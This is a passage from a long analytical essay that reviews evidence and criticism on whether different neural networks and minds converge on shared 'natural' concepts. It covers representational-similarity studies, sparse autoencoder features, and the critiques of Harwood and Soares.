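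They also disagree about why wider networks look more alike. Gröger and colleagues attribute much of this to chance. Bangachev and colleagues think at least some of it is real, because a wider network has room for attribute directions that interfere less with one another. They found that the learned directions get closer to perpendicular as width increases, while the original vectors don't, and they take this as evidence against the chance explanation. However, the shuffling test uses each network's actual vectors, so it doesn't require them to be random or perpendicular. In a test on real vision networks, the threshold rose with width, with a correlation of 0.88. Both effects could exist, but a real increase in similarity should remain after calibration, and most of the trend in CKA disappeared.

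### World models

The networks discussed so far represent still images, text and video. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict what will happen after an action. In each system, a fixed vision network turned a frame into a vector, and a predictor learned to produce the vector for the next frame. The predictors all had the same six-layer design, but each took its input from one of seven vision networks. Li and colleagues trained the predictors on five simulated tasks, such as moving through a maze, pushing a block and handling a rope.

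They chose one strong predictor as a reference and measured how closely the other predictors' nearest neighbours matched its own during training. Predictors based on SigLIP and MAE, two vision networks trained in quite different ways, became more similar to it on most tasks. Similarity usually fell at first, when the predictors began to transform their inputs, and then often rose again as they learned, so it wasn't simply left over from the vision networks.

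The predictor based on ResNet, an older type of vision network, stayed far from the reference throughout. It also planned poorly on most tasks, so the distance could be due to either its architecture or its low capability. Li and colleagues followed some predictors for about 50 rounds of training instead of 10, and similarity sometimes levelled off or fell. They didn't calibrate their scores, but they averaged over layers instead of picking the best match, and network width inflates nearest-neighbour scores only a little. A bigger concern is that successive frames of a simulation look almost the same. If the samples included such frames, they would be neighbours in any reasonable network's representation.

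Li and colleagues also used stitching, which tests whether one network can use another's representation. They took the first three layers of one predictor and the last three of another, and trained only small adapters to connect them. They then measured how often the combined system reached its goal in two of the tasks:

| System | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 alone | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| SigLIP alone | 1.00 | 0.86 |
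| MAE alone | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| DINOv2, then SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| SigLIP, then DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| SigLIP, then MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| MAE, then DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| MAE, then SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

The combined systems did well in the maze. In the harder wall task, combining DINOv2 and SigLIP cut their success rate by roughly a third, and systems that began with MAE failed almost completely. MAE alone succeeded 56% of the time with the same early layers, so Li and colleagues' suggestion that those layers lack information needed for planning can't be the whole explanation. A small adapter couldn't make the information in those layers usable by the other predictors.

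Li and colleagues divide each combined success rate by the product of the two original rates to allow for differences in ability. This overstates retention for weak systems. Joining two identical copies of a predictor with a success rate of 0.56, with no loss, would give $0.56/0.56^2 \approx 1.8$, or 180% retention, so the raw success rates are a better guide.

### Brain recordings

The hypothesis would be much more general if brains converged on the same representations as artificial networks. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that compared language models and related networks with brain activity. All the studies used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, while people read, listened or watched films.

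In 22 of the 25, the researchers used linear prediction rather than comparing neighbours. They gave a model and a person the same story or film, fitted a linear formula to predict the person's brain activity from the model's vectors, and measured the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. A high correlation shows that the model contains information related to brain activity, but not that the brain and the model organise it in the same way, because the formula can use a small part of the model's vectors and ignore the rest.

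López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models generally match the brain better. Antonello and colleagues found that the accuracy of predictions of brain activity rises with the logarithm of model size. But a larger model also has longer vectors, which give the formula more inputs. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. This resembles the width problem with CKA and makes the apparent effect of scale hard to trust.

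The evidence on training is mixed too. Aw and colleagues tested 25 models and found that training them to follow instructions improved their match to the brain by an average of 6%, but Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit once they controlled for model size. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, roughly as many as a child might hear, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. Training on more text improved the models' predictions but not their match to the brain, contrary to what the Platonic hypothesis would suggest.

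The review's most consistent finding is that a model's middle layers usually match the brain better than its last ones. Models trained on both text and images also tended to match it better than models trained on only one of them, although Small and colleagues found this in language and social areas of the brain but not in visual areas. The review rates each study as supporting or opposing its hypotheses, but doesn't combine the results to estimate how large any of these effects are.

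### What converges, and by how much

The best-supported claim is that as vision and language networks become more capable, they increasingly agree about which inputs are most alike. In the original study, the best-matched pair of networks shared on average 1.6 of the ten nearest neighbours for an image and its caption, compared with 0.1 for unrelated networks. The trend is almost unchanged after calibration and extends to video.

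The evidence doesn't support a shared geometry. Networks that place the same items close together still differ noticeably in the distances between them, and similarity across the whole space is above chance but doesn't reliably increase with capability. The claim also covers a narrow range of systems, almost all trained on pictures and text that people made or selected. The language models in the 204 pairs date from 2022 and 2023, and the largest model that Bangachev and colleagues tested had about 4 billion parameters, while the largest current models have more than a trillion. If the trend has continued, today's best models should agree more than these did, but none of these studies has tested this.

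## Whether similar representations support the hypothesis

Wentworth and Lorell treat similarities between neural networks as evidence that different minds converge on the same concepts. In *Natural Latents*, they point out that networks contain a lot of structure that people can interpret, and that engineers can merge two networks or graft part of one onto another. They also cite Huh and colleagues' finding that different networks have similar representations. They conclude from this evidence, and from how easily people learn each other's words, that convergence is the normal outcome, at least to a large extent.

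The hypothesis predicts some convergence. If every network had organised the same pictures in its own unrelated way, that would have been strong evidence against it. The findings therefore favour the hypothesis over the view that minds can divide up the world in countless equally good ways, but they give much less reason to prefer it to other explanations that also predict convergence.

Merging is the weakest of these pieces of evidence. Engineers usually merge copies of a single base model that were then trained differently, and such copies have similar concepts because they started out identical.

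### Four claims about convergence

"Networks converge" can mean at least four things:

- Geometry: networks agree about which inputs are alike.
- Variables: networks single out the same particular variables.
- Human concepts: those variables match concepts that people have.
- Natural latents: networks converge on those variables because they are natural latents.

None of these guarantees the next. If one network stores a gear's speed and temperature separately and another stores a rotation of the same two numbers, the networks get a perfect similarity score even though they don't single out the same variables. Two networks could also share a variable that nobody has a word for, such as a statistic of fur texture. Language models could share the concept "tree" only because they all learned it from people's sentences.

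Similarity scores measure only the first of these claims.

### One shared bit in a thousand

Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ each consist of 1,000 random bits. Their first bits are always equal, and all the other bits are independent. The shared bit is an exact natural latent, because you can determine it from either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone, and the two are independent given that bit.

Networks A and B copy all 2,000 bits into their vectors, in different orders. They get a perfect similarity score, but neither has done anything to distinguish the shared bit from the 1,998 private ones. Network C stores only the shared bit. If we write the bits as $+1$ and $-1$ and use a very large sample of inputs, the CKA score between C and A is

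$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2002}} \approx 0.045.$$

The 2 comes from the two copies of the shared bit in A, and $\sqrt{2002}$ is the overall size of A's table of covariances. The nearest-neighbour score would be barely above chance, since one bit hardly affects which inputs are close together in A. But C's variable is a function of what A stores, and also a function of what B stores. The translation theorem predicts this, because copying everything is one way to mediate.

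High similarity is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for sharing a concept. Two networks like C would also get a perfect score, so you can't tell from a high score whether a pair has found only the shared bit or copied everything.

Some real networks may be more like A and B than like C. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models with untrained versions that had random weights. The untrained networks were more alike, with an average CKA score of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. Nearest-neighbour scores, which depend much less on network width, were also higher for the untrained networks (0.592 versus 0.435).

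An untrained network has learned no concepts and probably just passes its input along in scrambled form, so that similar inputs stay similar. Training makes a network discard some information and emphasise the rest, which can lower its similarity to other networks even if they are all coming to represent the same few variables. Usama and Chang's scores therefore fit both their conclusion that training makes networks diverge and the possibility that networks converge on a small part of the input.

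### Broad categories and fine detail

Even the claim about geometry holds only at a coarse level for pictures and text. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the nearest-neighbour test with far more items to choose neighbours from. A vision network and a language model shared on average 1.35 of an item's ten nearest neighbours with 1,024 images and captions, but 0.08 with 15 million. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models stayed about as similar as before. Koepke and colleagues also found that the rise in similarity with capability levelled off for newer language models.

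They illustrate the drop with a picture of a car. In a small collection, its nearest neighbour in both networks may be the only other car. In a huge one, its nearest neighbours are cars in the same pose in the vision network, but captions about the same make of car in the language model. Agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, so the networks do share broad categories.

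In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that a change in scale explains at least part of the drop, because the ten nearest neighbours among millions are much closer than the ten nearest among a thousand. They also found that about 88% of the links shared by two networks' minimum spanning trees joined nearest neighbours, so You and colleagues' tree scores provide little evidence about larger structure. CKA doesn't give a clear answer either, because its trend after calibration depended on whether Shi and colleagues used the best-matching layers or fixed ones.

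Coarse agreement doesn't count against the natural abstraction hypothesis, which concerns concepts like "car". Captions rarely mention an object's pose, so a picture and its caption don't share that information, and a natural latent between them wouldn't include it. Agreement that is only coarse is a bigger problem for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which predicts a single shared model of reality.

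### Looking for the same variables

Researchers usually look for a network's individual variables among the features learned by a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Bangachev and colleagues used. But the method doesn't find the same features every time. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several autoencoders on the same language model, changing only the random starting point. Between 44% and 68% of one autoencoder's features had a close match in another.

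The features with the most effect on the model's predictions were often the least reproducible. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run. Delisle and Tan traced this to a few enormous values in the model's activations, which put up to 99.9% of the variation along a single direction. Each autoencoder rebuilt that direction from a different set of features. When they removed the direction before training, the share of top-50 features with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. The match rate across all features hardly changed. If two networks seem to have different features, the difference may therefore come from the autoencoders.

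*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for shared variables. They trained one set of features for four language models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters. The shared set explained 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' activity as a separate set for each model did. They then froze the features and attached models that had not been used to train them. One of these, Hunyuan-1.8B, did as well with the frozen features as with a set of its own.

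This shows that all the models contain the information needed to compute the same features with a simple linear formula. It is weaker evidence that each model singles those features out, because the training rewarded agreement, even when a new model was added. Networks A and B would pass a similar test for the shared bit.

Ognev and colleagues also tested whether the features match human concepts. They had software describe each feature, then checked how well the description predicted when the feature was active. Only about 11% of the descriptions passed, though features trained for a single model did no better. Descriptions that passed in at least one model usually worked in the others too. Many of the remaining features may have a meaning that the software failed to describe, but researchers who report only the features they can interpret will make networks seem to match human concepts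 more closely than they do.

Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) distinguish shared geometry from shared variables more clearly in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*. They gave 36 trained networks observations of the same galaxies from different telescopes. In all 139 comparisons, the representations at some layer had more galaxy neighbours in common than expected by chance. They then fitted a linear formula to predict a galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light that indicates its distance. They measured accuracy by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. Formulas fitted and tested on the same survey averaged 0.50. When they applied a formula fitted on optical images to infrared ones, or the reverse, every score was negative, with a median of −1.43.

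The representations from both surveys contain information about redshift, but in different forms. The translation theorem allows this, because it guarantees only that some function connects two latents, not that the same linear formula works for both. The result does show that we can't use shared neighbours to identify which variable two representations share. When Duraphe and colleagues statistically removed brightness, colour and redshift, most of the agreement about neighbours remained, so that agreement must have depended mainly on something else.

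### Information that networks share but hardly use

A network can also contain a variable without using it. Usama and Chang tested this in 16 language models from eight families, with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. The main comparisons included 14 of these models. The test used 800 multiple-choice and short-answer problems, 200 each from mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations.

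One experiment used a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict from one model's activity whether that model would answer correctly. When the same probe was applied to another model, its predictions were right 66% of the time. With shuffled labels the figure was 55%, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the probe beat that baseline by only about three percentage points.

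Usama and Chang next removed the part of a model's activity that the probe relied on, and only 1.5% of answers changed. That test used just the five problems that all 14 models had solved, so they repeated it with the 224 problems that at least ten models had solved. This time 5.5% of answers changed. They conclude that the models share information about correctness but barely use it.

The conclusion is plausible but hard to extend to concepts such as "tree". Whether a model will be right depends largely on how hard the problem is, and a model can work out an answer without using its estimate of the difficulty. The test also assumes that the information lies in a few linear directions, but the model may also encode it elsewhere. Removing a shared variable that the problem is about, such as the number of apples in an arithmetic problem, would be more informative.

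Ognev and colleagues did something closer to this when they strengthened the same feature in each of their four models. Every model's output shifted towards the same concept. But their scores for how each feature related to a model's inputs and outputs had average correlations of only about 0.5 between models, so the models seem to use shared features in partly different ways.

Usama and Chang also found that the models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). Mathematics was an exception, with scores of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. They suggest that few methods work for arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike. In other subjects, they think models that fail resemble one another because none has found anything specific to represent. If so, networks are sometimes similar because they have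 missed the structure of a problem.

### Shared data

The simplest rival explanation is that the networks learned from data produced by the same people. People decide what to photograph, how to frame it and what to write about it. A vision network and a language model could both have a concept of a car because people photograph cars and write about them, whether or not the structure of the physical world makes the concept a natural one.

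Training on shared examples or tasks makes networks more alike. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small networks and varied how many examples or tasks the two had in common. They then measured the mutual information between the degree of overlap and the similarity score, which was 0.360 for shared examples, 0.566 for shared tasks and 0.747 for both together. The ranking is tentative because the three figures come from different datasets, and both networks in each pair had the same architecture.

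The effect of tasks seems to count against the hypothesis. Both networks in that experiment saw the same pictures of coloured shapes and digits, and only the labels changed. Their representations were less alike when one network had to name the shape and the other the digit than when both had to name everything, so the pictures alone didn't determine what the networks represented. But a network that only has to name shapes doesn't need to represent digits, whereas the theory of natural latents concerns agents that predict everything they observe.

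The best reply to the shared-data explanation comes from chemistry, where the results don't depend on what people choose to photograph. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 networks trained on molecules, materials and proteins. Networks that read a molecule as a string of letters and symbols represented small molecules in similar ways to networks that used the positions of the atoms in space. Among networks that predict a material's energy, the more accurate ones had representations more similar to those of the best one.

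The pattern of bonds in a molecule may even be a natural latent. The string records which atoms are bonded, and one can nearly always work out the same bonds from the atoms' positions. Once you know the bonds, the exact positions add practically no information about the string. The pattern of bonds therefore meets the redundancy and mediation conditions, at least approximately. Edamadaka and colleagues didn't test whether the networks single out this pattern, but it would be worth testing.

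Their other findings support the rival explanation. Training data affected the representations more than architecture did. One network trained on small organic molecules differed from nearly all the others, including one with almost the same design that was trained on materials. When the networks received molecules very unlike their training data, nearly all of them produced similar representations that contained little information, so the networks again looked alike because they had failed.

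A second reply is that the shared-data explanation doesn't explain why people have the concepts that networks learn from them, and the hypothesis offers an answer. This is a fair point, but if networks do get their concepts from people, then networks trained on human data give us almost no evidence beyond what we already had from people.

### Shared architecture and training

Most of the networks in these comparisons are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and all of them learn by small adjustments that reduce their errors. These similarities could explain why their representations converge, and a different kind of mind might form different representations.

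The similarity of untrained language models supports this. So does *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), which reports that three left-to-right models had higher CKA scores with one another than with a fourth model that reads in both directions. Architecture predicted these scores better than the developer or the data source. But nearest-neighbour scores didn't separate the fourth model from the other three. Architecture may also explain why the ResNet-based predictor remained unlike the others in the world-model study by Li and colleagues.

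Architecture can't easily explain why vision networks and language models represent pictures and their captions similarly. Untrained networks form similar representations of the same text because they preserve its surface features. A photograph of a dog and the sentence "a dog on a beach" share no surface features, so untrained networks should hardly represent them similarly. Some learned structure must connect the two. The chemistry results also conflict with the language-model results on whether data or architecture matters more, so neither factor explains all the results by itself.

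A shared bias in training could also be how networks find natural latents. Learners that prefer simple solutions may favour small summaries, and a natural latent is the smallest summary that mediates. The two explanations would then be compatible, but someone would have to show that the bias leads to natural latents and not just to whatever is easy for a transformer to compute.

### What is a representation about?

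Suppose two networks each have an internal state that is active for pictures of dogs and for the occasional horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs, or it might represent dogs and badly lit horses. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the difficulty of deciding between these the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply it to claims that networks converge on reality. Correlation can't show what the state represents, because the state also correlates with the pattern of light that reaches the camera. Agreement between the two networks can't show it either, since they may also agree about the horses.

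The usual reply is that what a state represents depends on what the system uses it for. If a robot uses the state to decide when to fetch dog food, then entering that state at the sight of the badly lit horse is a mistake, and the horse is not part of the state's meaning. Some versions of this view base a state's function on evolution, which would exclude neural networks. Landau and Keren favour the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning can also give a state its function. To find out what a network represents, researchers would have to trace how later parts of the network use the state, which the tests that remove or strengthen a shared feature begin to do.

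The theory of natural latents also supports a partial reply. You can tell whether an animal is a dog from either a photograph of it or a recording of the sound it makes, but you can't tell from the recording how the animal was lit. "Dog or badly lit horse" therefore fails the redundancy condition, and so does the pattern of light. The conditions give a reason to prefer "dog" that doesn't depend on any particular network.

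This reply picks out a variable in the world but doesn't show that the network's state is about that variable. It also can't separate concepts that always coincide in the data. If everyone in the training data reports their values honestly, "what people value" and "what people say they value" are the same variable, and only new cases will show which one a network has learned.

### Results that would favour the hypothesis

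The most useful evidence would come from networks that share neither data nor design. *The Platonic Universe* (2025) argues for looking for it in astronomy, where different instruments observe the same galaxies and physics provides an independent account of what their observations have in common. Researchers could train one network only on infrared images and another, of a different design, only on spectra. The hypothesis predicts that both will single out the same physical quantities, such as distance or mass, more reliably than quantities that are just as easy to measure but affect only one instrument. People would still have built the telescopes, but the networks wouldn't have learned from human descriptions or from each other's data.

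A simulated world would give a cleaner test of whether naturalness is the cause. Suppose each picture contains a faint tint that is the same everywhere and a bright pattern that appears in only one corner. Networks should converge on the pattern if they keep whatever stands out, but on the tint if they favour natural latents, because the tint is redundant and accounts for what the parts of the picture share. The experimenters could then make the pattern appear everywhere, confine the tint to one corner, and check whether the networks' shared variable changes too.

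Convergence on a variable that people had no concept for would also be strong evidence, especially if scientists later found that the variable improved their own predictions. Shared human data couldn't explain such convergence, though a shared architecture still might.

Language models could provide a test as well. Bangachev and colleagues found that models agree more about common words than rare ones, as the shared-data explanation predicts. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that agreement should also depend on how closely a concept meets the mediation and redundancy conditions. Models should then agree more about a rare word for a well-defined substance, such as "xenon", than its frequency suggests, and less about a common but vague word, such as "nice", than its frequency suggests. Someone would first have to measure the mediation and redundancy errors for a reasonable number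 of words.

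## Whether the hypothesis claims too much to be tested

If one of these tests went against the hypothesis, a defender could still explain the result away by saying that the networks had the wrong sensors, too narrow a task or too little capacity. The hypothesis covers "a wide variety of cognitive architectures", and nobody has said exactly which ones. One reader of Chan, Lang and Jenner's review complained that whenever two systems failed to share a concept they ought to share, someone could answer that the claim was only about "most" systems.

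### A colour camera and a black-and-white one

Alfred Harwood, who later helped find the flaw in the August 2025 proof, developed this complaint in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024). He argues that when two systems share concepts, it is almost entirely because the systems are alike, not because the structure of the world leads systems to those concepts.

Two systems with the same goals might explore the same world, one through a colour camera and the other through an otherwise identical black-and-white one. The first would form the concept "blue" and the second wouldn't. Harwood expects that hardly anyone would count this against the hypothesis, because the difference obviously comes from the cameras. The hypothesis must therefore apply only to systems with similar sensors.

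He adds more conditions in the same way. The systems must live in similar environments, since people on North Sentinel Island, who have almost no contact with the outside world, presumably have no concept of a laptop. The systems must also have similar capacities, since a tarantula wouldn't form the concept "Bulgaria" even if it were exposed to lectures on Bulgarian history.

For goals, Harwood uses a game on a six-by-six board whose squares start out black or white at random. The player moves a cursor and can flip the colour of the square under it. Player A gets a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. A program of unlimited length could have a separate rule for each square and colour, 72 in all, but one that has to be short can use four by grouping the squares into "top half" and "bottom half". Player B has the same constraints but gets points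 for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle, so it will group the squares into "rim" and "middle" and has no use for A's categories.

Harwood thinks that if the hypothesis requires similar sensors, environments, constraints and goals, it comes close to saying only that identical systems have identical concepts. He calls this version the Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis.

The board game makes his case look stronger than it is, because most real environments have far more structure than the board does. The squares start out independent, so no part of the board carries any information about the rest, and the only exact natural latent between two parts is a constant. The players therefore have nothing in the environment to converge on, and any grouping has to come from their goals.

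One commenter pointed out that the players' categories would matter to both if they shared a board, since each would have to predict the other. Even a spectator has a reason to learn them. Suppose the spectator knows that either A or B has played a perfect game, but not which. The two finished boards differ on 18 of the 36 squares, some on the left and some on the right. Either side of the board therefore reveals the player's goal, which determines the whole board. This makes the goal an exact natural latent between the two sides, so a category that began as one agent's preference is now part of every other agent's environment.

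### What would count against it

Wentworth replied in the comments and accepted only one of the four conditions, that the systems need mostly the same environment. He doesn't think they need similar sensors, although systems with very different sensors would have to be more capable before they converged. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but they built instruments and found both concepts useful. The system with the black-and-white camera could similarly detect colour by taking pictures through coloured filters, which is how James Clerk Maxwell demonstrated colour photography in 1861.

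Wentworth also said that one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis would be to find that systems with different goals or constraints don't converge. He added that the goals and constraints must reward general-purpose capability, and that the systems must achieve it. Weaker systems may use only some of the natural abstractions.

Wentworth has several arguments for why goals should matter so little. One is that a system could do without natural abstractions by simulating every particle, but this might take exponentially more computation or data. Another is about chaos. Even if you care only about where one particular molecule of a gas will be in an hour, collisions erase nearly everything about the starting state except a few summaries, such as temperature and pressure, so any forecast you can make from realistic measurements depends on those summaries. He also compares some goals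 to a game whose winning condition you learn only near the end. Until then, you do best by collecting resources, information and tools that would help with almost any goal.

This makes the hypothesis refutable in principle, but a lot depends on what "general-purpose capability" means. If a system lacks the concept "tree", a defender can say that the system isn't general enough. If having such concepts is part of being general, the hypothesis is circular. Researchers could avoid this by measuring capability separately, with tasks chosen before anyone looks for the concept. The defender's excuse is also harder to make for the most capable current AI systems than it was for those of 2024.

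Defenders also switch between claiming that minds use the same concepts and claiming that they can learn each other's. Honeybees dance to indicate where flowers are. Harwood notes that people needed years of study to understand these dances, and managed it only because they wanted to. His critics count this as a success for the hypothesis, since people did learn to understand them. Another commenter mentioned deafblind people who follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face. These are good examples of general minds learning concepts despite very different senses or needs, but they don't show that minds use the same concepts by default. The difference matters for alignment, because if an AI system could learn "fairness" but never has, researchers won't find the concept by looking inside its network.

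Harwood complained that whenever he said many systems don't share concepts, people agreed at once and turned to another part of the hypothesis, without treating this as evidence against it. He asked one defender what would count as strong evidence against the hypothesis. The defender answered that different AI systems representing reality differently would, but also called the hypothesis more a useful frame than something to bet on. Another commenter thought the counting numbers were enough to prove that natural abstractions exist. These people were defending claims of very different strengths, so Harwood's complaint seems fair. He did also say that Wentworth's reply had cleared up a lot.

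### Colours, navigators and airspace

Human brains are all very similar, so large differences between people's concepts would count against the hypothesis. Readers of Wentworth's 2021 plan gave several examples of such differences. Languages divide colours differently, some ancient cultures had no number zero, and social scientists often belong to rival schools with their own concepts. American law once held that landowners owned all the air above their land, but lawmakers changed the concept of ownership after the aeroplane was invented.

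The most interesting example is traditional navigation in the Caroline Islands of Micronesia. A navigator sailing between two islands imagines a third and tracks its position against the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to understand this, and some took the third island for an emergency refuge, although it sometimes doesn't exist. The navigators had just as much trouble with Western maps.

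Wentworth replied that people's values and circumstances determine which concepts they use, but not which concepts are available. He thinks the available concepts are roughly discrete, like clumps of points on a graph. Different clustering methods will disagree slightly about the edges, and some will merge several clumps into one, but they won't produce a continuous range of answers. He treats the change in property law as correcting a poor definition, not changing the underlying concept.

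This works well for trees, because few things are halfway between a tree and something else, but badly for colours, because there is no gap between blue and green and a language can put the boundary almost anywhere. An object's exact colour might be a natural latent between two patches of its surface, but "blue" is only a coarse function of that colour, as "above 50°C" is of temperature. Moving the boundary slightly gives another concept that is just as redundant. The theory of natural latents therefore gives people a reason to agree on colour as a property, but not on where blue ends. A commenter on Harwood's essay said much the same about length, which different cultures measured in cubits, yards or metres.

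Another reply is that people learn words from very few examples, as *Natural Latents* emphasises, so they must start with a short list of likely meanings. But this doesn't show whether the short list comes from the world or from the human brain. The anthropologists had human brains and could watch the same islands and stars, but they misunderstood the navigators until they had studied the practice in detail.

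### Soares's review

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, reviewed Wentworth's technical work in 2023. He had independently hoped for something like natural abstractions, and explained their appeal using the same kind of forecast about a single molecule of gas. Even a superintelligence has to rely on the average energy per molecule if it can't simulate every collision, and a slightly cleverer one wouldn't find a better quantity to use. The hope is that the concepts "tree" and "window" are at least a little like average energy in this way.

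Soares praised Wentworth's intuitions, his ambition to solve the whole alignment problem and his willingness to think everyone else had missed something obvious. But he thought Wentworth regularly claimed more in plain English than the mathematics supported.

Soares's main example was the theorem about redundant information, which at the time required infinitely many variables. He wanted to know what it implied about windows, of which there are only finitely many. He had also found a case in which the result for infinitely many variables wasn't the limit of the results for larger and larger finite numbers, so he couldn't treat the theorem as a good approximation for large finite systems.

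Soares also criticised the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which starts by assuming that a short summary of the data exists. He thought this was close to assuming the conclusion, since the interesting question is why the world allows such summaries. Wentworth had argued that little information survives over long distances, and had treated this as if it meant the evidence about that information was also easy to summarise.

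A standard example from statistics shows that these are different. A lighthouse stands a known distance from a straight coast and flashes in random directions. You record where 1,000 flashes hit the shore and want to know where along the coast the lighthouse is. The unknown is a single number, but no short summary of the 1,000 positions keeps all the evidence about it. Their average locates the lighthouse no better than a single flash does. Wentworth conceded that this was a big gap he hadn't been paying enough attention to.

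He later said that they had talked when he was most optimistic about how widely his mathematics applied, and that he had underestimated how hard the finite case was. Someone who often discussed the work with him disagreed that he had oversold it, saying he had always described it as tentative.

The theory of natural latents answers the objection about infinity, since its theorems need only two observables. It leaves the question about summaries open, because it describes what follows if a small natural latent exists but doesn't explain why the world should contain many of them.

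Soares guessed that loosening the definition enough to include windows would admit an enormous number of natural abstractions, and that the ones a mind uses would then depend heavily on its architecture, training and goals. This is close to Harwood's view.

### Who chooses the observables?

The translation theorem assumes that two agents agree on some way of dividing part of the world into observables. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the observables as separate in space or time, but the mathematics doesn't require this, and different divisions can produce different natural latents.

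Suppose you have four photographs: Tom the cat in the kitchen, Tom in the hall, Felix the cat in the kitchen and Felix in the hall. You don't yet know the colour of either cat or of either room's walls, and the four colours are independent. The photographs have nothing else in common.

| How you divide the photographs | Natural latent |
|---|---|
| Tom's two and Felix's two | The colours of both rooms |
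| The kitchen's two and the hall's two | The colours of both cats |
| Tom in the kitchen with Felix in the hall, and the other two | All four colours |
| Any one photograph and the other three | The colours of the cat and the room in that photograph |

The last row covers four divisions, so there are seven in all, and each has a different exact natural latent. You can divide $n$ things into two groups in $2^{n-1}-1$ ways, which is about 34 billion for the 36 squares of Harwood's board.

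None of the seven latents is Tom's colour alone. To isolate his colour, you have to compare only the two photographs of Tom. But if researchers use human concepts to select the observables, it's not surprising that they find human concepts to be natural.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation partly solves this problem. It allows a separate latent for every group of observables that have something in common. For the photographs, it gives four latents, one for each colour, without anyone having to divide the photographs into two groups. But someone still has to decide what counts as a single photograph.

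Another suggestion is to favour latents that cover more of the world. Features that all cats share appear in many places, whereas one cat's genome appears only in that cat, so the shared features are more likely to matter to any given agent. One reader objected that what matters about cats depends on the agent. For example, a mouse needs to avoid the cat every time, however much cats have in common.

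Even the counting numbers don't fit the definition easily. A reader of Chan, Lang and Jenner's review asked where the number three is in a rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor. You can't work out the number from any one of those objects. It becomes redundant if each observable is a collection of three things, but then someone has already sorted the collections by number.

### Reading a person's values

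The same problem is more serious for values. Suppose half of all people care about privacy, and you want to know whether Alice does. Her answer to a survey question matches her real attitude 90% of the time. A single action, such as accepting or refusing a website's cookies, matches it 70% of the time. The two kinds of error are independent.

Her attitude then mediates exactly between the answer and the action, but it fails the redundancy condition badly. The answer leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about her attitude, and the action leaves 0.88. The answer and the action share only about 0.08 bits, so a constant latent has much smaller errors. If we choose the latent with the smallest errors, we ignore her attitude.

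Combining more observations can make it easier to infer Alice's attitude. If her actions are independent given her attitude, the majority of 25 actions will match it about 98% of the time. Enough answers would reveal her attitude almost perfectly, and so would enough actions.

But people's errors about themselves are rarely independent. If Alice gives flattering answers, a thousand of them may reveal only how she likes to describe herself. If we divide her answers into two batches, the natural latent between them will be close to what she says she values. If we divide her actions instead, it may be closer to her habits. Both latents can meet the conditions almost perfectly, so the conditions can't determine which one an AI system should respect.

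One reader of the 2021 plan doubted that an AI system could work out the human concept of justice from the physical world, because the concept probably depends on social instincts that evolved partly by accident. But the reader added that an otherwise unnatural concept becomes natural if influential agents use it, and Wentworth agreed. An AI system that predicts people well may need some model of what they consider just. That possible need is a better reason to expect its network to represent human values than any general claim about physics, but such a model could also include people's mistakes and hypocrisy.

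### Conditional theorems

Wentworth and Lorell can reasonably answer that their mathematics does not depend on a claim about most minds. The translation theorem covers any two agents that meet its conditions, whatever their goals, sensors and architectures. *Natural Latents* describes convergence as outside its main focus, and suggests only that many optimised systems will often use natural latents where these exist.

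None of Harwood's examples contradicts this. Systems with different cameras don't make the same predictions about coloured light, so the theorem doesn't apply to "blue". It could still apply to the shapes of objects, which both cameras record.

However, this defends the theorems, not the hypothesis. Someone examining an unfamiliar network wants to know in advance whether it's likely to contain "tree". To apply the theorem, they would first have to check the network's predictions and estimate the errors of its latents, which may be harder than looking for "tree" directly.

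Harwood suggested proving that an agent can't achieve its goals better than chance unless it uses certain abstractions. The researcher Alex Altair suggested to him that small changes in an agent's goals might change its concepts only slightly, so that only very strange goals would lead to very strange concepts. Proving either claim would help connect the theorems to the hypothesis. Harwood knew of no work on either.

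### Three narrower hypotheses

The hypothesis would be easier to test if its supporters replaced it with claims about particular concepts and systems. Three possible versions are:

| Version | Prediction | Refutation | Use for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical quantities | Systems that predict gases or machines well without simulating every particle have variables equivalent to temperature or rotation speed | A system predicts equally well at a similar cost, but no simple formula recovers these quantities from it | Small |
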